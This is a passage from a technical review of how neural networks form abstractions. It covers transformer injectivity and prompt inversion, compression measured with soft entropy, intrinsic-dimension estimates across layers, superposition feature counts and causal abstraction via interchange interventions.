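*i-RevNet* needed a special design to keep all the information in its input, but standard language models already do this, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). In it, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely gives different prompts different activation vectors at the last token.

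1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activation vectors as a function of the network's weights. If every component of the network is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so is this distance. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, and they construct one.
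3. Random starting weights from a continuous distribution land on such a thin set with probability zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend regions of weight space but almost never flattens a region into a thin set. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends from one pair to all of them.

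Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several language models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between activations was 0.001 in the first layer and more than 0.6 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Storing each weight in only 4 or 8 bits did not cause collisions either.

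Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from activations, using an algorithm called SipIt. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until the network produces the observed activation vector, then does the same for each later position. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. It requires the model's weights and the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the vector at the last position alone determines the prompt, but they left an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

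The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. A vector of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an arbitrary sequence of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits to specify. Some of those sequences must therefore share a vector, so "lossless" cannot hold for every prompt on real hardware. This does not contradict the experiments, because ordinary text is far more predictable than arbitrary sequences. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, SipIt still works if the error in each activation vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors for any two candidate tokens at that position.

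"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" describes hidden states as "not abstractions but the prompt in disguise" because the prompt can be recovered from them. This rules out abstraction only if abstraction requires losing information, and under the geometric definition it does not.

### A coarser measurement of language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, presents the training of language models as lossy compression. It measures information with a soft-entropy estimator, a smoothed version of binning that requires little enough compute to use on large models.

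1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and drops its size.
2. Choose 100 random reference points on the sphere of vectors with length 1.
3. Compute the cosine between the activation vector and each reference point, and turn the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax. A nearby point gets a high probability.
4. Average these probabilities over all the activation vectors in the sample and compute the entropy of the average.
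5. Do the same for the vectors that share a label, such as the same current token. The overall entropy minus the average entropy within labels is the estimate of the mutual information.

Each entropy is divided by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over the layers. The softmax is also adjusted to the layer's width so that wide and narrow models are comparable.

The softmax acts like added noise. Suppose there are two equally common tokens and two reference points, and the softmax assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to every vector for the first token and 0.1 and 0.9 to every vector for the second. The exact vectors identify the token, so they carry 1 bit of information about it, but the estimate is only 0.53 bits. In the full method, turning a vector by a hundredth of a radian typically changes each probability by about 3%, so small differences between vectors barely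 affect the estimate. With 100 reference points, the estimate for a layer cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints saved throughout the training of OLMo2 7B, a language model. They took the current token as the input X and the next token as the target Y. Information about both rose early in training. Then, as the model's prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. When the labels were three or four tokens long, both quantities eventually fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path to the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model did not compress meaningfully. The two phases in OLMo2 7B also appeared with 50 reference points and with other texts.

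This improves on the early experiments because it concerns full-sized models, and growing activations cannot lower the estimate by saturating the units. But a shared offset could lower it. If training added the same large vector to every activation vector, they would all point in nearly the same direction, and the estimate would fall even though the differences between them were unchanged.

The fall also does not show that activations lose information about the prompt as a whole, because each label covers only one to four tokens of a prompt that may be hundreds of tokens long. Activations that depend less on the current token may depend more on earlier ones. Conklin and colleagues' comparison of models gives some support to this, since models with a larger share of information about preceding tokens, and a smaller share about the current one, did better on benchmarks.

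Their claim that the models approach "optimal compression" is based on the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). They count a model as optimal if it lies on the line where this ratio is 1, and report that 75 models from several families cluster near that line. They acknowledge that the line is a simplification and that the true frontier may be below it. In the earlier example of noisy labels on even and odd numbers, from *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, the true frontier is far below the line. The minimal sufficient representation is on that frontier, yet it keeps 2 bits about the input and 0.40 about the label, a ratio of only 0.20. The next word is often uncertain even given all the preceding text, so the true frontier for language models could be below the line for a similar reason.

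With short labels, the line is not a strict limit. The data processing inequality guarantees I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) only if Z depends on X alone, but a language model's activations also depend on earlier tokens. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a layer might contain a lot of information about the next word and very little about "in". A ratio near 1 is therefore a useful description of a model, but not proof that the model has discarded everything irrelevant.

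Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 models on six benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.52 between the ratio and average performance. Their strongest correlation, 0.76, was between performance and the information that activations hold about which of two answers human raters preferred. This shows that better models retain more of that kind of information, but it doesn't directly measure how much they discard. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their data were often more relevant or more correct, which would help explain the correlation. The 47 models come from only six families, so their results are not fully independent.

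### How image networks lose track of position

Research on image networks gives a clearer account of which information becomes hard to recover and how. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, 2023) studied small, smooth deformations that slightly shift, stretch or rotate parts of an image. They measured a layer's sensitivity to deformations as the average squared change in its activations when an image is deformed, divided by the average squared distance between its activations for two different images. They measured sensitivity to random pixel noise of equal size in the same way.

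In trained networks, sensitivity to deformations relative to sensitivity to noise fell from layer to layer. Networks with lower relative sensitivity at the output also made fewer errors. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. Training made the networks more sensitive to random noise, so they did not become insensitive to everything.

Tomasini and colleagues identify two mechanisms. Spatial pooling merges neighbouring positions, which a filter can learn to do by giving them similar weights. Channel pooling combines filters that detect shifted, rotated or stretched versions of the same feature. To separate the two, they randomly rewired the connections between channels while leaving each filter intact, which destroys channel pooling but not spatial pooling. Relative sensitivity still fell with depth in the rewired networks, but by less, so both mechanisms contribute.

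Spatial pooling also explains the greater sensitivity to noise. A ReLU removes the negative half of the random fluctuations, and the positive half then adds up when the network averages over positions. With tanh, positive and negative fluctuations largely cancel, so the effect is much weaker.

These are measurements of distance, not of bits. For example, suppose we blur a row of pixels by replacing each value with the average of itself and its left neighbour, counting the first pixel's missing neighbour as zero. We can recover the original row exactly by working from left to right. But an error in any blurred value affects every pixel recovered after it, so the reconstruction gets worse along the row. Similarly, pooling can make position much harder to read while leaving it recoverable.

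### Lost to whom?

The findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because each one assumes a different noise level or a different decoder.

| Source | Finding | Noise level or decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby | Tanh layers lose information about the input | 30 bins per unit |
| Saxe and colleagues | ReLU layers do not | 100 bins across the range of activations, or noise added for the analysis |
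| Goldfeld and colleagues | Noisy tanh layers lose information as classes cluster | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in every hidden unit |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | The last convolutional layer determines the image | The network's exact inverse, at the computer's numerical precision |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Different prompts have different activations | Exact real numbers in the proof; in the tests, any distance above 0.000001 |
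| Conklin and colleagues | Larger models lose information about recent tokens | Directions only, compared with 100 random reference points |
| Tomasini and colleagues | Image networks become less sensitive to deformations | Distances relative to those between different images |

The version of code D with position units at 0.01 is consistent with both sides. Without noise, it holds all 4 bits exactly, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result would lead one to expect. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each unit, it holds just over 2 bits, because shape and colour survive but position is almost gone. How much can be read also depends on the decoder. Without noise, a linear decoder with unlimited weights can read the position perfectly, but if the weight vector for each position is limited to a length of 10, the decoder gets only about 0.12 of the 2 bits. Usable information makes this kind of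 limit explicit.

The discarding view therefore fails as a general account of trained networks if it refers to exact mutual information. It can still be right about information at a stated noise level, which can be chosen using the network's performance. Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifiers made about 50 errors in 10,000 both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 with noise of 0.5. Their accuracy evidently doesn't depend on any distinction that noise of 0.1 wipes out. If nuisance information were measured at the highest noise a network tolerates, it would count as discarded when it was too faint for the network's accuracy to depend on it. This version of the discarding view depends on geometry, because noise wipes out a distinction only when the activation vectors are close together.

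## Whether abstraction lowers or raises dimensionality

Nuisance information is hard to measure in a large network, so many researchers measure dimension instead. If a network becomes more abstract by suppressing irrelevant variation, describing its more abstract layers should take fewer coordinates. Image classifiers fit this expectation near their output. In language models, however, grammar and meaning become readable in the layers where the estimated dimension is highest. These results conflict partly because "dimension" refers to several properties of a layer.

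### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any spot on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced an estimator of intrinsic dimension called TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It uses only the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest.

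1. Suppose that the data around a point have d dimensions and a constant density. Only the nearest neighbour lies inside the ball of radius r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball.
2. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. The nearest neighbour therefore lies within r₂/μ of the point with probability μ^(−d), for any μ above 1.
3. This is the probability that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ, and it does not depend on the density.

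On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half the time. In a plane this happens a quarter of the time, and in ten dimensions about once in a thousand. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. For 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet, TwoNN gave 2.01.

The estimate depends on how far apart the neighbours are. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 when they used about 1,000 of the points, but it rose when they used many more, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect their distances. The usual remedy is to vary the scale, by dropping points or using more distant neighbours, and look for a range over which the estimate stays constant. GRIDE, an extension of TwoNN, compares each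 point's distances to its kth and 2kth nearest neighbours.

Even at a suitable scale, these estimators underestimate true dimensions above about 20, so researchers treat high estimates as lower bounds.

### Image and protein networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks that classify photographs. For pictures of a single category, the dimension typically rose in the early layers, peaking between 100 and 120 in most of the networks, and then fell towards the output. For pictures from all categories together, the last hidden layer had a dimension between about 12 and 25, although it contained hundreds or thousands of units. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. In untrained networks,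 the dimension stayed about the same across layers. In a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the last hidden layer kept a high dimension.

The late fall supports the view that abstraction is compression. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes a mundane cause that may explain the early rise. If one coordinate of the data varies far more than the others, the points form a long, thin strand, and the estimated dimension is close to 1. If photographs differed mostly in brightness, for example, a layer that evened out the brightness would raise the estimate without adding new variation. In the paper's artificial data, the dimension fell steadily from layer to layer.

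Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied transformers that learn without labels by predicting parts of their input. In the largest protein model, the dimension of the representations rose to about 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output. To find where the model encoded biological relationships, they measured the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that were its distant evolutionary relatives. This share was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the larger image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object where the dimension reached a local minimum of about 22. They therefore recommended using a dip in dimension to find the layers richest in meaning.

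### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections. For each sequence, they recorded the activation vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole sequence. They then estimated the dimension of the set of vectors with GRIDE, at a scale where the estimate was stable.

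The dimension was of the order of 10 in every model, so the points filled only a tiny part of the available space. It peaked in the middle of the network. The peak started around layer 6 or 7 and mostly ended by layer 20, though in OPT it came later, between layers 17 and 23. Most models had a second, smaller peak near the output, but in OLMo this peak was as high as the main one. Repeating part of the experiment with 128-token sequences gave very similar results.

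The peak depends on what the models have learned. It was absent in untrained models and grew as Pythia trained. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low in all layers. This suggests that the peak doesn't arise just because the last token's vector combines information from more tokens at each layer, since the shuffled sequences also had 20 tokens to draw from.

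Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer. The classifiers were most accurate, or nearly so, within the peak at judging whether a sentence was well formed, whether it made sense and whether it described events in a plausible order. They became less accurate at reporting the sentence's length and at detecting particular words, though word detection tended to recover in later layers. The accuracy of linear classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews also levelled off within the peak.

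Accuracy on grammar, meaning and the two practical tasks mostly stayed high after the dimension fell. The peak therefore marks where these properties first become readable, but reading them does not require a high dimension. "Transfer" in this study means training a new classifier for a new task, so the results do not show that the peak layers encode factors along parallel directions.

Next-word prediction tended to be better when the peak started in an earlier layer (the rank correlation between starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). This correlation was computed from 15 combinations of model and text collection, and combinations that share a model are not independent.

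Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may partly explain their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues, who averaged the vectors of all tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours. The choice of test can matter a lot, as code D shows. If its position units were active at 10 instead of 1, each object's three nearest neighbours would be the other objects at the same position, and only one of them would have the same shape. A linear classifier would still read shape perfectly. A nearest-neighbour test favours layers in which little varies besides the property being tested, whereas a trained classifier can find the direction that encodes the property even when much else varies.

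### Which similarities the middle layers lose

To compare layers, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. Let r^A_ij be the rank of input j among the neighbours of input i in space A, with rank 1 for the nearest. The imbalance from A to B is

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r^B_ij, summed over the pairs with r^A_ij = 1.

The sum has one term for each of the N inputs, so Δ is twice the average rank in B of the nearest neighbours in A, divided by N. For 10,000 inputs, Δ is 0.0002 if every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B. If the two spaces are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1. A Δ of 0.1 means an average rank of 500.

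Δ can differ between the two directions. For example, Δ from a map to longitude is low because towns that are close on the map have similar longitudes, but Δ from longitude to the map is high because towns with nearly the same longitude can be on different continents.

In the language models, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the peak in dimension. Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak had been far apart near the input. Cheng and colleagues infer that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation, but the measurement does not support so strong a claim. A layer can rearrange neighbours without losing information, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's vector almost surely determines the prompt. Near the input, the last token's vector also mostly reflects that token, so much of the similarity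 that disappears is probably between final words.

The imbalance between different models was low where their peaks coincided, so sequences that were close in one model tended to be close in the other. This relationship was not symmetric when one model's peak was higher. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in the other models better than those models' neighbours predicted theirs.

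### Dimension and brain recordings

If the peak marks abstract processing, its layers might also resemble the brain's response to language. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested this with brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. They fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the scans and measured how well it predicted new ones. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the scans better (correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 across four models). But the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of a layer's variance tracked prediction about as closely (0.86 to 0.96), so the scans gave little reason to prefer intrinsic dimension to a simpler measure of linear spread.

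*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) is a larger study that covered six language models and three speech models, and added recordings from electrodes in nine people. Across all layers and models, the correlation between a layer's dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. The layer that best predicted brain activity was usually at or next to the peak in dimension, whereas the last layer was always best at predicting the next token.

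They also ran two experiments that went beyond correlation. Training a layer of a speech model to predict the scans raised both its dimension and the amount of meaning a classifier could read from it. They then raised dimension without any learning by giving each word a random vector and passing it through random sine functions. These features predicted the scans poorly, levelling off at a correlation of about 0.04 with brain activity beyond a dimension of 150, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features. The random features show that high dimension is not sufficient for predicting brain activity, but not whether it is necessary.

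### A layer cannot add true dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising estimates cannot be intrinsic dimensions. Almost every component of a network is Lipschitz, which means that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L (self-attention needs separate treatment). Schulte and Rügamer define dimension by how quickly the share of the data within a distance r of a point shrinks as r approaches zero. A layer that stretches distances by at most L maps everything within r of a point to within L·r of the point's image. The fixed factor L does not affect the rate of shrinking in the limit, so the share around the image cannot shrink faster than the share around the original point, and the dimension cannot rise.

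The result is a geometric counterpart of the data processing inequality. It applies to a whole layer, but Cheng and colleagues followed only the last token, whose vector also depends on the other tokens' vectors in the layer below, so the theorem alone does not rule out a rise there. But Schulte and Rügamer also argue that a language model with a finite vocabulary and limited prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. These produce finitely many points in each layer, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. By this definition, the dimension is zero in every layer of a language model, as it is in codes A to D.

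Schulte and Rügamer traced the rising estimates to a change in the distances between points. In the early layers of three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours were at distances 1 and 1.5, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of 2.5, and adding 4 to both distances would raise the estimate to 10.5. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the eigenvalues, the kind of matrix-based measure that Skean and colleagues use. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that published dimension profiles reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

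The argument rules out reading the estimates as true dimensions, but they can still be read as dimensions at a stated scale. Facco and colleagues had already dismissed the dimension in the limit of ever finer scales as irrelevant in practice. A large molecule can in theory move in three directions per atom, but most of those movements are tiny, so the useful dimension is the number of larger ones. A layer can raise this number. Suppose the points form a strip 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide, with neighbours about a centimetre apart. At this scale the strip is effectively a line. A layer that widens it to a metre makes it a two-dimensional sheet at the same scale, although its true dimension was already 2. Dimension at a stated scale, like information at a stated noise level, can therefore increase when a network amplifies faint differences.

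There is also evidence against the claim that the estimates reflect linear spread. In the last hidden layer of one network studied by Ansuini and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. When they generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times higher than for the real activations. Neighbour distances therefore depend on curved structure that the covariance does not describe. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* that intrinsic dimension tracks the meaning of composed phrases, while linear dimension tracks their superficial form. Two measures can respond to different properties even when their profiles across layers are similar.

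### Low entropy and the pull of shared words

Skean and colleagues linked the low-entropy middle layers of language models to abstraction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those layers separate meaning from wording. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but meant something else. A layer passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor.

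Shared words misled the models at every depth, though less so in later layers. With vectors averaged over all tokens, performance often dipped in the middle of the network before recovering. Linear classifiers were also worst at identifying the current token in these middle layers, so the layers had made the wording harder to decode without representing meaning any better. Scores on standard tasks such as classification and retrieval also dipped there, although clustering and reranking did not show the same pattern. The dip came at 40% to 60% of the network's depth, where prompt entropy reached its lowest point and began to recover. The best layers were usually near the end.

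This counts against treating the lowest-entropy layer as the most abstract one. It does not show that entropy causes the dip, since one model had a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant. It also does not directly contradict the peak that Cheng and colleagues found. Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens of one text are spread, whereas they measured dimension across the last tokens of thousands of texts. The tokens within each text can move closer together while the texts move apart.

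### Counting features instead of directions

A layer may also encode more features than it has units, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few members of a large dictionary of directions. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activation in the dictionary, the number of effective features is

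F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6.

In the small language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 dictionary features active in an early layer of about 500 units. Their paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another, but by either figure the layer encodes far more features than it has units. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end. They compare this pattern to the one Ansuini and colleagues found, which has only one rise.

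One of their experiments supports the link between abstraction and compression. They trained a network on addition modulo 53, a task that networks often memorise long before they learn the general rule. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to answer new problems correctly. Changes in this number are more meaningful than its absolute value, which depends on the size of the dictionary and can grow when a weakly regularised autoencoder keeps splitting one feature into several.

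### What each definition predicts

The direction of an arrow, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, shows how these quantities can differ. One layer could encode the angle with two units, as its cosine and sine. Another could use 100 units that each respond to a narrow range of angles, with slight overlaps. Both layers determine the angle, and both have a local dimension of 1 because the points form a closed curve. But the curve spreads over two linear directions in the first layer and up to 100 in the second, where an autoencoder might also yield 100 features. The second layer also makes many more groupings of angles readable, because a linear classifier can pick out almost any collection of ranges there but can only separate one unbroken range from the rest in the first layer.

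If abstraction discards information, it should lower local dimension. When a layer stops encoding a continuous nuisance, such as lighting, its points no longer vary in that way. Their linear spread can still be high. For example, a classifier could map all pictures in each of 1,000 categories to a single point and place the points on separate axes. Such a layer would be minimal for the task and have a local dimension of zero, yet its points would spread over 999 directions. The late fall that Ansuini and colleagues found fits this prediction, while a rise in eigenvalue entropy is weak evidence either way.

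Under the geometric view, abstraction lowers the linear dimensionality of the average vectors for the factor combinations. If three two-valued factors each have a constant direction, the eight averages span three dimensions, compared with up to seven if the factors interact freely. Perfectly constant directions also limit how many groupings of the combinations a linear classifier can separate. The layer's total dimensionality could still be low or high, because the layer may store any number of other factors.

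Manifold capacity is higher when representations have low dimension within categories and high dimension between them, and a single dimensionality estimate for the whole layer combines the two. This may explain some of the difference in dimensionality between image classifiers, which bring representations of the same category closer together, and language models, whose middle layers have to distinguish thousands of unrelated texts.

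None of these definitions determines the number of features, though discarding memorised detail should reduce it. The definition of natural latents does not specify how they are encoded, so it implies nothing about any of these quantities. A causal definition also implies nothing about them, because a network can ignore a direction no matter how much its activations vary along it.

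## Whether the network must use an abstract feature

A linear classifier can read shape from a layer with code D even if the rest of the network never uses shape. Some researchers therefore prefer a causal definition, under which a feature is an abstraction of a network only if the network's answers depend on it in the same way that some simpler algorithm's answers do. To test this, they change the feature while the network is running and see how this affects the answer.

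### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules with fixed values. The network is the low-level model L, with a variable for each unit. The algorithm is the high-level model H, with a few variables such as "these two shapes match". An alignment between them has two parts:

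1. a division of the units into groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftover units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm;
2. for each high-level variable, a map from the activations of its group to the variable's values.

These maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

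τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where Solve gives the values of all the variables after the model has run. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a matching task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm records whether each pair matches in two intermediate variables, M₁ and M₂, and answers yes if M₁ and M₂ are equal.

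A small network for the task, adapted from theirs, receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, which are 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Its first hidden layer has the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. Let p be their sum and q the sum of the other two. The later layers compute ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q), which is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 means the answer is yes.

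The alignment assigns the first two hidden units to M₁ and the other two to M₂. An interchange intervention tests this alignment by running the network on a base input and a source input, then running it on the base input again with the M₁ units fixed at their values from the source run.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | M₁ units | M₂ units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | square, square | square, circle | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
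| Source | square, circle | circle, circle | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with M₁ units from the source | square, square | square, circle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm also gives yes when M₁ is changed to "different" and M₂ is already "different". The change to yes could not have come from copying the source's answer, because both original runs gave no.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Here they agree on all 256 combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 100%. If the network had a fifth hidden unit that was 1 when the first pair matched but had no outgoing connections, a probe could read M₁ from it perfectly. Yet copying the unit's value would never change the network's answer, whereas changing M₁ in the algorithm should change the answer in half of the combinations. The accuracy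 for this unit would be 50%, so it would fail the causal test even though it would pass both the information-theoretic and the geometric tests.

### How much a high-level variable may discard

M₁ treats the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike, since both mean that the first pair differs. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment consists of three operations: dropping variables, merging groups of variables and merging values. Causal abstraction therefore also discards information, but it does so from the description of the network, while the network itself may keep all of it. For example, an invertible network such as *i-RevNet* can have a causal abstraction with only one yes-or-no variable.

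Values can be merged safely only if they have the same effects. If the later layers had no connection to the second hidden unit, the network would still count a square followed by a circle as a mismatch, but not a circle followed by a square. Setting M₁ to "different" would then have no definite effect on the answer.

Researchers in causal inference call the requirement that rules this out the abstract invariance condition. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, explain it with cholesterol. HDL cholesterol lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to some level depends on the mixture. Formally, let f be the rules of the low-level model and u the influences that nobody observes. For any two low-level states v₁ and v₂,

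if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)) for every u.

In one of their examples, three districts vote for candidate A or B, and the majority wins. Replacing the three votes with the number of votes for A satisfies the condition. Treating counts of two and three as the same value also satisfies it, because A wins either way, but treating one and two as the same would not, because A loses with one vote and wins with two. The condition resembles sufficiency, except that the summary has to preserve the effects of interventions as well as predictions.

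Kroeger and colleagues cite a proof that, when the low-level rules are unknown, only a representation that merges nothing is guaranteed to satisfy the condition. Even merging a picture with a rotated copy could violate it if the outcome depends on orientation.

Their own contribution is to use known invariances. If certain changes to a variable never affect anything it directly influences, one can safely merge all values that those changes connect, and no coarser grouping is guaranteed to be safe. This guarantee depends on the invariances being correct. The merged classes resemble the orbits that Yu and colleagues use to define abstractions. In an experiment with about 6,000 chest X-rays, representations trained to ignore changes such as shifts, flips and blur gave better estimates of a treatment's effect than those trained without these invariances, at every representation size they tried.

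*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) relaxes the condition with "projected abstractions", which allow a high-level intervention to correspond to several low-level ones with different effects. Roughly speaking, setting total cholesterol then means choosing a mixture of HDL and LDL according to some rule, and the effect is an average over those mixtures. According to Kroeger and colleagues, this requires extra assumptions about the rule and lets one work out fewer effects from the available data.

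Researchers know the rules a trained network follows, so they can test directly whether merged activations have the same effects. They have more trouble finding the right groups of units.

### Features spread over many units

Training rarely assigns each variable its own units. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the matching task in earlier work, they could not align the algorithm with sets of units, but they could after rotating the layer's activation space. A distributed interchange intervention rotates the activations in this way, copies some of the new coordinates from the source to the base, and reverses the rotation. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the network's answers after these interventions agree with the algorithm's.

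Rotations are enough if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues did not want their theory to assume this, so their definition allows any invertible change of coordinates. One reason is that some small recurrent networks store a sequence in "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position.

### Any network, any algorithm

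This freedom can make a feature appear to affect the answer when the network ignores it. Suppose a layer has code B, (s, c), and the network reports shape by reading the first unit and ignoring the second. A roundabout algorithm could instead compute the product g = s·c and then multiply g by c to get the shape back. The change of coordinates that maps (a, b) to (a·b, b), but leaves points with b = 0 unchanged, is invertible and turns (s, c) into (g, c). Copying g from a source input and reversing the change of coordinates sets the first unit to g·c, which is the algorithm's answer. Copying c instead also produces the algorithm's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the algorithm uses colour and the network ignores the colour unit.

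No invertible linear map can do this with one coordinate for each variable. A linear coordinate for g would have opposite values for a red square and a blue circle, although both have g = 1. The average effect of copying these two values into a given base would therefore be zero, as it would for the two objects with g = −1. But the algorithm requires the first unit to be positive in one case and negative in the other, which is impossible if the averages are equal.

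Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of the problem. If the change of coordinates can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
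3. From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition makes the proof possible. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them and store it in a separate coordinate. The third condition ensures that some activations produce whatever answer the algorithm requires after a swap. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely meet the second condition before training. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that language models give different prompts different activations, which supports the condition after training too. Exact information can't measure abstraction in these models because their activations identify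 the input, and an unrestricted causal definition is trivial for the same reason.

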